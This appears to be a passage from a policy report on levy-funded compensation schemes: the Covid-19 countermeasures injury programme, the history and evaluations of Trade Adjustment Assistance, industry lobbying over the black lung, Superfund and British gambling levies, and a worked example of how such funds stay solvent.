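People who believe that a Covid-19 vaccine injured them have to use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and other products used in a declared public health emergency. Its money comes from yearly appropriations rather than a levy, and KFF could find little information on how much it holds.

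| | Vaccine programme | Countermeasures programme |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose, plus interest | Yearly appropriations |
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Staff at HRSA |
| List of presumed injuries | Yes | None for Covid-19 vaccines |
| Legal fees | Usually paid | Not paid |
| Appeal | To a judge, then an appeals court | Internal review only |
| Decided claims that qualified | 50% overall, 77% in fiscal 2016–2025 | 1.8% |
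| Total paid | $5.67 billion | Just over $13 million |

The countermeasures programme had received 14,733 claims by March 2026 and decided about half of them. It had found 135 eligible and paid 81. Three-quarters of the payments were for less than $10,000, and one payment of $5.9 million made up nearly half the total. Of the 6,827 decided claims for Covid-19 vaccines, 95 qualified.

So few claims succeed probably more because of the countermeasures programme's rules than because it has no levy. The programme requires stronger proof, and most people have to make their case without a lawyer or a list of presumed injuries. Congress could change those rules without taxing anyone. A lack of money may matter more for the waiting time, because the programme's staff and budget did not grow to match the surge of Covid-19 claims that began in 2021.

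Lawyers for claimants want to move Covid-19 vaccines into the levy-funded programme. Maglio (2026), who represents such claimants, explains that the health secretary would have to add the vaccines to the table and Congress would have to vote to tax future doses. The tax would then pay for injuries from doses given years earlier, just as the black lung fund began by paying for past harm.

The vaccine fund is much better placed to absorb the cost of Covid-19 vaccine injuries. Americans received over 670 million Covid-19 doses between December 2020 and May 2023. If these doses led to awards as often as other vaccines do, and at the average 2025 amount, the fund would owe about 1,300 people some $175 million, or less than 4 percent of its balance. Deciding the claims would be much harder than paying them. People have filed 10,981 claims over Covid-19 vaccines, and if all of them moved to the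 vaccine program, its eight special masters would need more than eight years to decide them.

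## Why did Trade Adjustment Assistance never get its levy, and did it help workers?

Congress twice passed a law creating a trust fund for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but neither fund received any money. Congress never put customs revenue into the 1974 fund, and President George H. W. Bush blocked the import fee that would have paid for the 1988 fund. The programme ran on general revenue until its authority expired in 2022. The best evidence suggests the programme raised the earnings of the workers it accepted, at least for several years, but it reached only a minority of those who lost jobs to imports.

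### The promise of 1962

The idea for Trade Adjustment Assistance came from David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers. In 1954, as a member of a federal commission on foreign trade, he proposed that the government help communities, companies and workers hurt by lower tariffs. He argued that the government had a particular duty when its own decision put people out of work. The commission rejected the proposal by 16 votes to 1, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history that the research organisation Equitable Growth wrote with job losses from AI in mind.

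Senator John F. Kennedy put the idea into a bill that same year. As president, he made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which gave him wide power to cut tariffs. Freer trade would benefit the country as a whole, and the government would help the people it hurt. Eligible workers could get 65 percent of their old wage for up to a year, less any unemployment insurance, and for longer if they were retraining. The government also paid for training and for moving to a new job.

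To qualify, workers had to convince the Tariff Commission, a federal body that investigated imports, of three things:

1. Imports of a competing product had increased.
2. The increase resulted "in major part" from a tariff cut that the United States had made in a trade agreement.
3. The imports were the major factor in the workers' unemployment.

The second point was especially hard to prove, because imports can rise for many reasons. When the commission turned down tile workers in Cincinnati in 1970, some of its members attributed the imports mostly to the growth of Japanese industry. Workers in that position had lost their jobs to imports but received no adjustment assistance.

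Nobody qualified in the programme's first seven years. Equitable Growth counts 26 petitions before November 1969, all unsuccessful. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* counts 18, also all unsuccessful.

The first approvals came on 3 November 1969, for workers at an Armco Steel pipe mill in Pennsylvania and two U.S. Steel plants that made transmission towers. The law had not changed, but the U.S. Tariff Commission's *Annual Report of the United States Tariff Commission* (1971) records that three commissioners asked whether the workers would have kept their jobs without the extra imports from tariff cuts, which is an easier test than the statute's "in major part". Commissioner Will Leonard dissented, arguing that the approvals treated those words as if they were not in the statute.

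The commission then split evenly on five petitions from shoe workers in Massachusetts. The law let the president break ties, and President Nixon approved all five.

### The 1974 fund

The programme lost its supporters because of its slow start. Unions began to call it "burial insurance", and the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, came out against it. Nixon proposed to phase it out and give all unemployed workers better benefits instead.

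Congress expanded Trade Adjustment Assistance in the *Trade Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1975). Imports only had to have "contributed importantly" to job losses, and workers no longer had to trace those losses to a tariff cut. The Department of Labor took over eligibility decisions and had 60 days to make each one.

The act also provided for an Adjustment Assistance Trust Fund and authorised Congress to fill it with as much customs revenue as the programme needed, but Congress still had to appropriate the money. Dorn (1982), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a critical study for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the fund "was never created" and that the programme's money came from general revenue through an ordinary Labor Department account.

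Even a working fund would not have charged importers anything new. The act would only have reserved some of the customs duties they already paid into the Treasury. Duties were also an awkward way to fund aid for workers, because each tariff cut reduces the revenue from a given amount of imports while exposing more workers to competition.

The easier rules made the program grow much faster. In the 12 years under the 1962 rules, the government approved petitions covering about 54,000 workers and paid them $85 million. Between April 1975 and September 1981, it approved petitions covering about 1.3 million workers and paid them $3.87 billion. Nearly 700,000 of those workers qualified in 1980, when car makers were laying off many workers.

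That made the programme an obvious target when President Reagan set out to cut the budget. In August 1981 Congress reduced the weekly allowance to the level of ordinary unemployment insurance and generally limited workers to 52 weeks of the two combined. Dorn puts the cost of allowances at $1.4 billion in fiscal 1981 and an estimated $102 million in fiscal 1982. The same law abolished the empty trust fund and authorised appropriations for only two years, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations*.

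The Labor Department also became much stricter. GAO's *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982) found that the department denied about 60 percent of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85 percent in 1981. Equitable Growth reports a much higher approval rate for 1980, 81 percent, probably because it counts workers rather than petitions. Applications also fell, and one expert thought many workers believed Congress had abolished the programme.

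### The 1988 import fee

In August 1988 Congress tried again, this time with a real levy. Importers would pay a fee of up to 0.15 percent of the value of their imports, or $30 on a $20,000 car, into a new trust fund.

The obstacle was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which then governed world trade and did not let countries use import fees to raise revenue. Congress therefore told the president to negotiate a change that would allow any country to charge a small fee for this purpose. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* set out what would happen next:

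- If the GATT rules changed, the president would tell Congress, and the fee would start 30 days later.
- If they had not changed after two years, the fee would start anyway, unless the president determined on that day that it was not in the national economic interest.
- If the president blocked the fee, Congress would have 90 days to overturn the decision with a joint resolution.

The fee was therefore the default, but the president could stop it alone. The two years ended on 23 August 1990 without a change in the rules, and Bush signed the determination that day without giving reasons in it. There was a respectable case against the fee, because breaking GATT rules could have provoked retaliation from other countries. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Bush also wanted to end the whole programme, so Congress had left the decision to an opponent of the programme. Congress did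 not overturn his decision, which would have required two-thirds of both houses if he had vetoed the attempt.

The decision also stopped the trust fund and changes to the eligibility rules for workers and firms, because the fund was due to start on the same day as the fee and the rule changes a year later.

At its maximum rate, the fee would have raised about $750 million in 1990, when the United States imported roughly $500 billion of goods. In 2017, when goods imports had reached about $2.3 trillion, it would have raised about $3.5 billion. Congress gave the programme $790 million that year, according to the Department of Labor.

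### Living from one deadline to the next

Without its own income, the programme depended on Congress to keep renewing it. The Congressional Research Service lists 16 laws between 1981 and 2011 that extended the programme or its funding, one of them for only five weeks. The programme's authority lapsed for about three months in 1985 and 1986, for ten months in 2001 and 2002, and for over a year from the end of 2007, though appropriations kept it running during the last gap.

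The uncertainty made the programme harder to run. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year, so they could not count on keeping permanent staff to advise workers.

Supporters of Trade Adjustment Assistance usually won improvements when a president needed votes for a trade deal. Congress added help for workers hurt by trade with Mexico and Canada when it approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. In 2002 Democrats refused to renew the president's negotiating powers unless Congress also renewed the programme. In 2011 the House passed a renewal on the same day as trade agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea. Trade deals gave supporters leverage that advocates of most other aid for the unemployed lack, but even small fixes had to wait for a trade bill.

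The last authorisation ended in June 2021. For a year the programme continued under narrower rules that excluded workers in services and many whose employers had moved production to countries such as China. From 1 July 2022 the U.S. Department of Labor could not consider new petitions. Workers whose employer already had approval lost their eligibility if they were laid off after that date. This happened to about 1,925 people at Electrolux in Tennessee, according to the department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025).

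People kept applying, and by 3 March 2025 the department had 1,147 petitions, covering an estimated 192,296 workers, that it was not allowed to investigate. The worker count overstates how many people lost help, because the estimates come from the petitions and some petitions concern layoffs at banks and department stores, where a link to trade may be hard to show.

The programme's appropriation fell from $466 million in fiscal 2023 to $29 million in fiscal 2024. It can't fall to zero, because workers who qualified before the cutoff have a lifetime right to training. States must keep the programme available to them even in years when nobody uses it. The department has asked for $28.8 million for fiscal 2027, most of it for this purpose.

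In March 2026 Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to renew the programme for seven years with wider eligibility and more money. Her office's announcement, *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (2026), mentions no levy to pay for it.

### Proving why a job was lost

The 1974 rules made it easier to qualify, but the department still had to decide what had caused each layoff. Investigators often surveyed a company's customers to find out whether they had switched to imports. When that didn't settle the matter, they looked for a connection in industry-wide data.

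Neither method worked well. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) found vague criteria, inconsistent decisions and delays, and that most non-union workers had never heard of the programme. Dorn quotes a former investigator, Marc Goodman, who recalled managers urging staff to worry less about consistency and more about how many reports they finished.

Under the 1974 law, once a group of workers had qualified, its members could collect payments for later layoffs over the next two years, even if imports had nothing to do with those layoffs. The government could therefore pay them while refusing someone who had lost a job to imports.

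One proposed remedy was to approve whole industries instead of individual layoffs. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) concluded that this would probably make more workers eligible but be difficult to design. Critics of the programme object to sorting workers by cause at all, since someone who loses a job to a recession or a new machine needs help just as much. Its defenders reply that trade layoffs follow from government policy and tend to hit whole towns at once. That is a reason to give those towns extra help, but it does not make it easier to establish what caused a particular layoff.

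### Did the help work?

Early reviews were unfavourable. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974 to New England* (1978) found that payments usually came late and were often wrong, and that workers rarely used the employment services. Two evaluations by Mathematica, a policy research company, compared participants from the 1970s and 1980s with people who had received only unemployment insurance. Neither found that the programme's services or training did much to restore lost earnings.

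Mathematica led a larger evaluation of the programme as it operated after 2002. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Four years later the participants had almost caught up with this group in employment and earnings, and by some measures they were slightly ahead. But they had given up wages while they trained, so their total income over the four years was lower, even counting the programme's payments.

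The companion report, *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Dolfin and Schochet, 2012), added the cost of government services and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. This estimate leaves out any benefit from making trade agreements easier to pass.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the inconsistent decisions that GAO had criticised to measure the effect of approval. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, even within the same industry, and petitions were assigned to investigators nearly at random. If workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators later earn more on average than similar workers whose petitions went to strict ones, approval is the likely reason.

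The later version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* used census records on 300,000 workers and found that those approved for assistance earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of the decade, but it may have lasted longer in states with longer courses. Sánchez's office cites the $50,000 in support of the renewal bill but does not mention that the gain fades.

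A smaller part of the programme, wage insurance, subsidised work instead of training. It began as a pilot in 2002 and became permanent in 2009 (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). It paid workers aged 50 or over about half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 in all. Someone who went from a $45,000 job to a $35,000 job could get $5,000 a year for two years.

The same researchers compared workers just above the age limit with workers just below it, who are alike in most other ways. Equitable Growth reports that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job in the first two years, after which the difference disappeared. They earned $18,000 more in total over four years. The researchers calculate that the subsidy returned more money to the government than it cost.

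| Study | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolfin and Schochet | Participants and similar people who claimed unemployment insurance | 4 years | Net loss to society of $53,802 per participant |
| Hyman | Workers whose petitions went to lenient and to strict investigators | 10 years | About $50,000 more in earnings |
| Hyman and colleagues | Workers just over and just under 50 | 4 years | About $18,000 more in earnings |

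The first two studies' dollar figures measure different things, since the $53,802 includes the government's costs and the $50,000 counts only workers' earnings. Their conclusions still conflict, because Hyman also estimated that the programme's benefits to society exceeded its costs.

The comparison groups are probably the main reason the findings differ. Laid-off workers who expect to find a job soon have little reason to enrol, so participants may have had worse prospects than the claimants Mathematica matched them with, in ways its data could not show. That would make the programme look less effective than it was. Hyman's method largely avoids this because workers did not choose their investigator.

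Timing also explains part of the gap between the two studies. Many of the workers in Mathematica's study were looking for jobs during the Great Recession, when new skills were worth less. The study's four-year follow-up counted all the wages lost during training but only some of the gains afterwards. The short follow-up can't explain the whole gap, however, because the gains Hyman found were largest in the early years.

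Hyman provides the stronger evidence that approval raised earnings, but his method measures the effect on borderline cases, where the outcome depended on which investigator handled the claim. Workers with an obvious claim may have gained more or less. The wage insurance result is also convincing, but it applies to people close to 50 and may not hold for 30-year-olds.

### How many workers did it reach?

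Economists estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Trade Adjustment Assistance covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, including people who had lost jobs to imports from countries other than China. At that rate, covering 2 million workers would have taken about 15 years. Fewer than 50,000 workers a year entered training, the part of the programme that Hyman credits with the lasting gains.

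Denying workers help may also have hurt the president's party in elections. Yotam Margalit, a political scientist, found that in the 2004 election, jobs lost to foreign competition turned voters against the president's party more than other job losses did. The effect was larger where the department had denied help to a larger share of applicants.

A levy would have solved only some of these problems. The law already let the department request whatever it needed for weekly allowances, but it capped annual spending on training. More money could have paid for more training if Congress had raised the cap, but it would not have helped workers who had never heard of the programme or could not prove that they had lost their jobs because of imports.

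The fee's main value might have been protection from budget cuts. Congress cut the programme in 1981 largely because its cost to the general budget had risen sharply, and a fee that grew with imports would have weakened that argument. But the fee could not have prevented the 2022 shutdown, which happened because the programme lost its legal authority to accept new workers.

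## Can industry influence be kept out of a fund that industry pays for?

Laws can keep companies away from decisions about who receives a fund's money, but they can't stop companies from lobbying legislators over the levy rate. That lobbying has worked best when a tax was about to expire, because the industry then only had to block a vote to renew it. Officials and claimants' lawyers can also influence a fund, so shutting out the companies that pay does not make it impartial.

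### What is capture?

The theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler argued that industries seek out regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit, contrary to the common assumption that it exists to protect the public. In trucking, one of his examples, a rule that limits who may carry freight protects existing hauliers from new competitors, so they can charge more. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although the two are now closely associated.

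Critics think Stigler generalised too far. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), says the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but not the environmental and other social regulation that was spreading when Stigler wrote. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in ProMarket (2021) that industries usually fight the rules that are supposed to benefit them. For example, established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, though they stood to gain most from them. Carpenter adds that Stigler considered only capture that restricts competition.

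Most remediation levies fit the critics' account better than Stigler's. Coal companies did not want a tax on coal, and they gain by weakening it. The vaccine programme is closer to Stigler's account, because manufacturers got a liability shield along with the tax. An industry that proposes its own levy, as some AI companies have, may also hope to shape the terms.

Regulatory capture is hard to prove, though Carpenter and Moss (2013) observe that people often blame it when regulation disappoints them. Proof requires showing that an industry lobbied and that the decision went its way when it would probably have gone differently without the lobbying. In a levy-funded scheme, the decisions worth influencing are the levy rate, the rules on who gets paid, and what to study or repair.

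### Lobbying over the rate

The coal tax was due to fall by more than half at the end of 2018 unless Congress extended the higher rates. Lawmakers from both parties tried to extend them that year. The attempt failed after the National Mining Association lobbied House Republican leaders not to take it up, according to Reuters' *Coal lobby fights black lung tax as disease rates surge* (2018). Lobbying records showed that Peabody, Arch and Consol, three large coal companies, had also brought up the black lung fund in meetings with lawmakers.

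The association argued that companies had been paying too much at a difficult time for mining, and that the fund was paying undeserving people. Bruce Watzman, its head of regulatory affairs, said that "more often than not" the industry was compensating current or former smokers, but admitted he had no research to support this. A government lung specialist replied that smoking does not cause black lung, and medical experts said the disease is easy to identify on x-rays.

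That reply is right about lungs scarred by coal dust, but the programme also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking can cause. Still, the Department of Labor considers other causes before it approves a claim, and it turns down most applicants. Watzman offered no evidence that smokers were getting most of the money.

The lobbying probably contributed to the tax cut, though Congress often misses deadlines even when nobody lobbies it to. Morgan Griffith, a Republican from a Virginia district with many sick miners, wanted to see a forthcoming GAO report first. But the industry got what it had asked for, and no member of Congress had to vote for it. Watzman declined to name the members who opposed an extension.

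Miners then had to campaign to get the old rates back. Some rode a bus for ten hours to see Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader. McConnell gave them two minutes and did not comment on the tax, according to *US coal miners lobby Congress to fund Black Lung Trust Fund*. The higher rates returned in 2020.

The oil and chemical industries had the same advantage for much longer. After the Superfund taxes expired in 1995, opponents only had to keep Congress from renewing them, and they succeeded for a quarter of a century. Both taxes are now back. The chemical tax expires in 2031, so its opponents can again wait for it to lapse and block a renewal, but the oil tax has no expiry date, so its opponents would need to pass a repeal.

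In February 2026 two Republicans, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming and Representative Mike Carey of Ohio, reintroduced the Pay Less at the Pump Act, which would repeal the Superfund oil tax (Borst 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). Carey argues that cheaper energy makes goods cheaper throughout the supply chain.

Ending the oil tax would barely lower gasoline prices. A barrel holds 42 gallons, so the 2023 rate of 16.4 cents a barrel is about 0.4 cents a gallon. Even if refiners passed on the whole saving, a driver would save about 6 cents on a 15-gallon tank. The loss to Superfund would be much larger, since the oil tax supplied about 62 percent of the tax money available to it in fiscal 2025.

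The industries also complain that they pay twice, once through the tax and again to clean up their own sites. Supporters of the tax reply that someone has to pay for orphan sites, and that the public had even less to do with the waste than the industries did. Oil companies have a weaker complaint than chemical companies, because the 1980 law excludes crude oil and fuel from the substances that make a company liable for cleanup.

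### Who decides who gets paid?

Coal companies influence who gets paid mainly by contesting claims one at a time. The director of a Virginia black lung clinic told Reuters that the companies often hire doctors to dispute miners' test results. Consol disputed a claim by Kennith Adams, who has advanced black lung, arguing that he was not working for the company when the illness began. Adams had worked for Bishop Coal, which Consol later took over. Employers are entitled to contest claims, and a dispute like this affects only one miner.

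The health secretary can change the vaccine programme's rules for everyone by adding injuries to its table, after consulting the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines. In January 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. abruptly removed almost half of the commission, according to the Bloomberg editorial *RFK Jr.'s vaccine skepticism is entering a new phase* (2026). Two of those removed were Veronica McNally, a lawyer at Michigan State University, and Wendy Lane, a doctor at the University of Maryland, neither of whom had finished their term. The health department did not respond to a request to confirm the removals (Awesome Capital's *Members removed from federal vaccine injury advisory group* (2026)).

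Six months earlier, in a July 2025 post, Kennedy had accused the programme of corruption and inefficiency and said it failed to compensate injured people quickly and fairly, according to ASCP's *HHS Secretary Aims To Overhaul National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2025), a news summary from a pathologists' society. He also objected that it protects manufacturers from lawsuits. In June 2025 he had removed all 17 members of a different panel, the CDC committee that recommends vaccines, calling it "little more than a rubber stamp" and promising a "clean sweep" to restore public confidence (CBS News' *RFK Jr. removes every member of CDC vaccine advisory committee*).

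The Bloomberg editorial warned that Kennedy could fill the commission with allies who would support adding autism to the table, which could bankrupt the fund. It also warned that he might drop vaccines from the programme, exposing their makers to lawsuits and causing shortages.

Kennedy is right that the programme is slow, but it lacks special masters, and appointing new advisers won't add any. Its slowness also isn't evidence of corruption. Critics fear what the new members might do. The commission only advises, so a compliant one would mainly help Kennedy by not raising expert objections that opponents could cite in court. Removing a vaccine from the programme would take an act of Congress.

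Legal limits of this kind can delay an official without resolving the dispute. After a court defeat halted meetings of the CDC committee, the administration changed the committee's charter in ways that may give anti-vaccine activists more influence, according to AP's *The Trump administration just updated rules for CDC's vaccine advisory panel* (2026).

Claimants' lawyers also have a stake in the rules, because every injury added to the table brings them more paid work. But excluding them would be a mistake, because they know where the rules fall short. Congress chose to balance the interests by reserving one seat on the commission for a lawyer who represents injured people and another for a lawyer who represents manufacturers.

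### Britain's voluntary gambling donations

In Britain the dispute over gambling money has mostly been about what research and other work it should fund. Until 2025 the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, required every licensed operator to donate each year to organisations that research, prevent or treat gambling harm, but it could not set the amount. Many operators did not pay their fair share, and people suspected the industry of influencing how the money was used, according to the *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) by DCMS, the culture department.

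Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, education and research. In 2016 its trustees defended having people from the gambling industry on their board as "only sensible and pragmatic", since the industry provided most of its budget (GambleAware (2016)). The charity later said that, as safeguards, it had invited officials to observe its meetings, published the minutes and appointed a trustee to deal with conflicts of interest. It also called for a compulsory levy (GambleAware).

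Another protection was that the regulator, rather than the charity or its donors, chose the research questions, according to a disclosure in *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care-related contexts* by Forward, Bramley and colleagues. In 2024 the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, examined a complaint backed by the campaign group Good Law Project and was satisfied that industry money did not affect GambleAware's decisions. The campaigners replied that the National Health Service (NHS) had refused GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics since 2022 (Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware's independence and closes case* (2024)).

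The best evidence of harm concerns gambling education. *Agnogenic practices* (Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) analysed three industry-funded programmes that taught young people about gambling. It found misleading summaries and references that made the programmes look better supported than they were, in ways that served the industry. The study's method can't show whether any donor asked for this, and the study did not compare these programmes with ones funded in other ways.

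Good Law Project's main complaint was that GambleAware promoted self-restraint instead of examining what gambling companies do. It said that 60 percent of the industry's profits come from the 5 percent of customers who are problem gamblers or at risk. If that is roughly right, companies have a strong reason to prefer lessons in self-control to limits on their products, and a charity they fund can recognize that preference without being told.

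Industry money may also have left some subjects unstudied. The 2024 review *Treatment of harmful gambling* found little research on treatment in Britain and suggested that countries with levies, such as Australia, may have produced more, though it did not compare countries systematically.

There is less sign of influence on treatment. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, found no evidence that the industry had influenced the services of GamCare, the charity that runs the national gambling helpline, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). The industry donated £7.5 million to GamCare in 2024/25. A counsellor treating one person probably has less room to favour a donor than someone writing a lesson for thousands of schoolchildren.

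### The levy that replaced them

The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the money customers stake minus the winnings they receive. The main rates come from the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*:

| Business | Share of the previous year's yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
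| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls and adult arcades | 0.2% |
| Family arcades, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |

For example, an online company that takes £500 million in stakes and pays out £450 million in winnings has a yield of £50 million and owes £550,000. Society lotteries, which raise money for good causes, pay 0.1 percent on a different base. The National Lottery is exempt.

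The government set different rates based on how closely it associated each kind of gambling with harm, and on the higher fixed costs of businesses with premises. Only 24 percent of industry respondents to its consultation agreed with the charging plan, compared with 60 percent of public health and treatment organisations. Some companies complained that charging every licence would tax the same business twice. The government then raised its proposed rates slightly, because the original rates would have brought in about £84 million a year and it wanted £90 million to £100 million. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament that the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year (Murray 2025).

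| Purpose | Share | Approximate amount | Who chooses the projects in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England |
| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department |
| Research | 20% | £24 million | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |

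The amounts cover Great Britain, and the Scottish and Welsh governments choose their own treatment and prevention projects. Putting a national research funder in charge is close to what *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* had proposed, which was to have a body unrelated to the industry, such as the Medical Research Council, distribute the money.

A board of ten officials oversees the gambling levy and recommends how to divide the money, but it doesn't pick projects. The culture department and the Treasury must consent to the spending (DCMS's *Gambling Levy Programme Board* (2025)). The public bodies that award the money meet in a second group, which has no gambling industry representative. Its members must declare their interests and leave any discussion where they have a conflict (DCMS's *Gambling Levy Delivery Group* (2025)).

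The conditions for prevention grants go further. OHID's grant notice, *Gambling Harms Prevention*, required charities to give up direct industry funding from April 2026, apart from lottery money, and to commit to having no board members with links to the industry. Charities also had to redesign any materials they had developed with gambling companies.

### The first results

In April 2026 OHID named 33 organisations that would share £25.4 million over two years and published the amount for each (OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026)). GamCare got the largest allocation, £4 million. GamCare and two other charities, Betknowmore and YGAM, together received about 39 percent of the money. Some of the old system's organisations, including GamCare, carried on, so the requirement to redesign materials matters.

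The list had grown to 40 by November, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026). One addition was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by parents whose son died by suicide after becoming addicted to gambling. It campaigns for much stricter rules on gambling companies, so those companies would be unlikely to choose to fund it.

Funding for NHS clinics has also risen. The specialist clinics used to cost about £7 million a year, and the levy will provide £15.9 million for regional NHS gambling services in 2026/27, according to Hodgson's (2026) parliamentary answer, *Gambling*. UKRI has set up a national research centre, according to Amusement Network's *UK launches largest independent gambling harms research centre funded by statutory levy*.

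The levy provides steadier income than donations did, but the change disrupted existing services and hasn't yet given charities steadier contracts. GambleAware closed in March 2026. GamCare's average staffing fell from the equivalent of 241 full-time employees to 198, and it lost its contract for helpline services in Wales. Its treatment contracts with NHS England last only one year. The government plans to abolish NHS England and hand the commissioning to regional health boards from April 2027, so treatment providers may face a second reorganisation.

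It is too early to say whether fewer people are being harmed, because responsibility for commissioning treatment changed hands only in April 2026. In March 2026, Murray told Parliament (*Gambling*, 2026) that the first annual report on how the money was spent should appear that summer.

Some public health officials think the levy still leaves services too close to the industry. ADPH (2026), the association of public health directors, wants general taxation to pay for research, treatment and harm reduction. That would remove one awkward incentive, since the levy brings in more money when people lose more on gambling. But a budget that depends on general revenue can shrink, as Superfund's did.

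### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The evidence is strongest for putting the rate in permanent law. The coal industry's tax cuts and the oil and chemical industries' long tax holiday came when Congress let a deadline pass. The oil tax is now permanent, so its opponents have to win votes in both houses, which is much harder. But a permanent law can preserve a bad rate, and the original coal tax was far too low. Britain put its rates in regulations that Parliament approves, which makes them easier to correct but also easier to cut.

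The case for keeping payers off grant panels is good but indirect. The study of youth education suggests that industry-funded work can drift towards the funder's interests even when the money passes through a charity. Nobody has yet shown that levy-funded work is better. Researchers could test this by repeating the study's analysis on the materials that charities have had to redesign.

Publishing decisions makes influence easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. GambleAware published its minutes, which let critics quote the trustees' defence of industry board members. Reuters could use lobbying records to identify the coal companies that had raised the black lung fund with lawmakers, but not to identify the members of Congress who blocked the extension.

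Officials run the system that keeps companies out, so safeguards against officials need to be different. The slow procedure for amending the vaccine programme's injury table may have protected the table so far, though the department may not have been ready to propose a change. Britain's levy has less protection of this kind. The law reserves the money for gambling harm, but the regulations do not say how to divide it, so ministers could move money from research to treatment without asking Parliament to change the regulations.

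## What decides whether a levy-funded scheme stays solvent?

A levy-funded scheme stays solvent if its income can rise when costs go up or when the industry it taxes shrinks. That usually means someone needs both the power to change the rate and a reason to use it. Congress kept that power over the coal tax but left the rate too low for years. American bank regulators set their own levy and have raised it to rebuild their fund. The Nuclear Waste Fund has roughly $50 billion, but the government never opened the repository the money was meant for.

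### The balance equation

One equation describes the finances of all these funds:

next year's balance = this year's balance × (1 + interest rate) + levy rate × taxed quantity − costs

A positive balance earns interest. A negative balance is a debt, and the fund owes interest on it.

Suppose a fund collects a levy of $1 a ton on 100 million tons of a product in its first year and spends $100 million, so it breaks even. Sales then fall by 5 percent a year while costs stay the same, and the interest rate is 4 percent.

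| Year | Tons sold | Levy income | Costs | Balance at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
| 2 | 95 million | $95 million | $100 million | −$5 million |
| 5 | 81 million | $81 million | $100 million | −$50 million |
| 10 | 63 million | $63 million | $100 million | −$221 million |

About $197 million of the final debt is missing levy income, and the other $24 million is interest. A levy of $1.23 a ton from the start would have covered all ten years. If Congress waited until year 11 to act, it would have to set the levy at $1.82 a ton just to stop the debt from growing.

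To stay solvent, a fund with a debt and a shrinking tax base must collect more than its yearly costs. If the levy covered only those costs while the debt grew by 4 percent a year and sales fell by 5 percent, the debt per ton sold would double about every eight years. The black lung fund has been in roughly this position since 1990.

### What a better rate rule does

Congress could index the levy to inflation. It could also have an agency set the rate every year to cover expected costs plus any debt. In the table below, the agency assumes that sales will be the same as last year, so its sales forecast is always slightly wrong.

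| Rule for the rate | Levy in year 10 | Debt after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $1.00 | $221 million |
| Rises 2 percent a year | $1.20 | $144 million |
| Reset every year | $1.59 | $5 million |

Indexing the levy removes only about a third of the debt, because it corrects for inflation but not for falling sales, which are the main problem here. It would remove a smaller share than the table shows if the fund's costs rose with prices, as black lung benefits roughly do. If costs rose by 2 percent a year, the fixed levy would leave a debt of $327 million and the indexed levy $249 million.

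The yearly review nearly eliminates the debt even with a crude forecast, because each year's rate corrects for the previous year's error. But companies would pay 59 percent more per ton by year 10. A higher levy may also reduce sales further, an effect the example does not include.

### Why the bills arrive late

The example keeps costs flat while sales fall because claims can take decades to decline, even though a smaller industry does less harm. Coal dust can take many years to disable a miner, so this year's claims reflect how many people worked in the mines long ago and how much dust they breathed.

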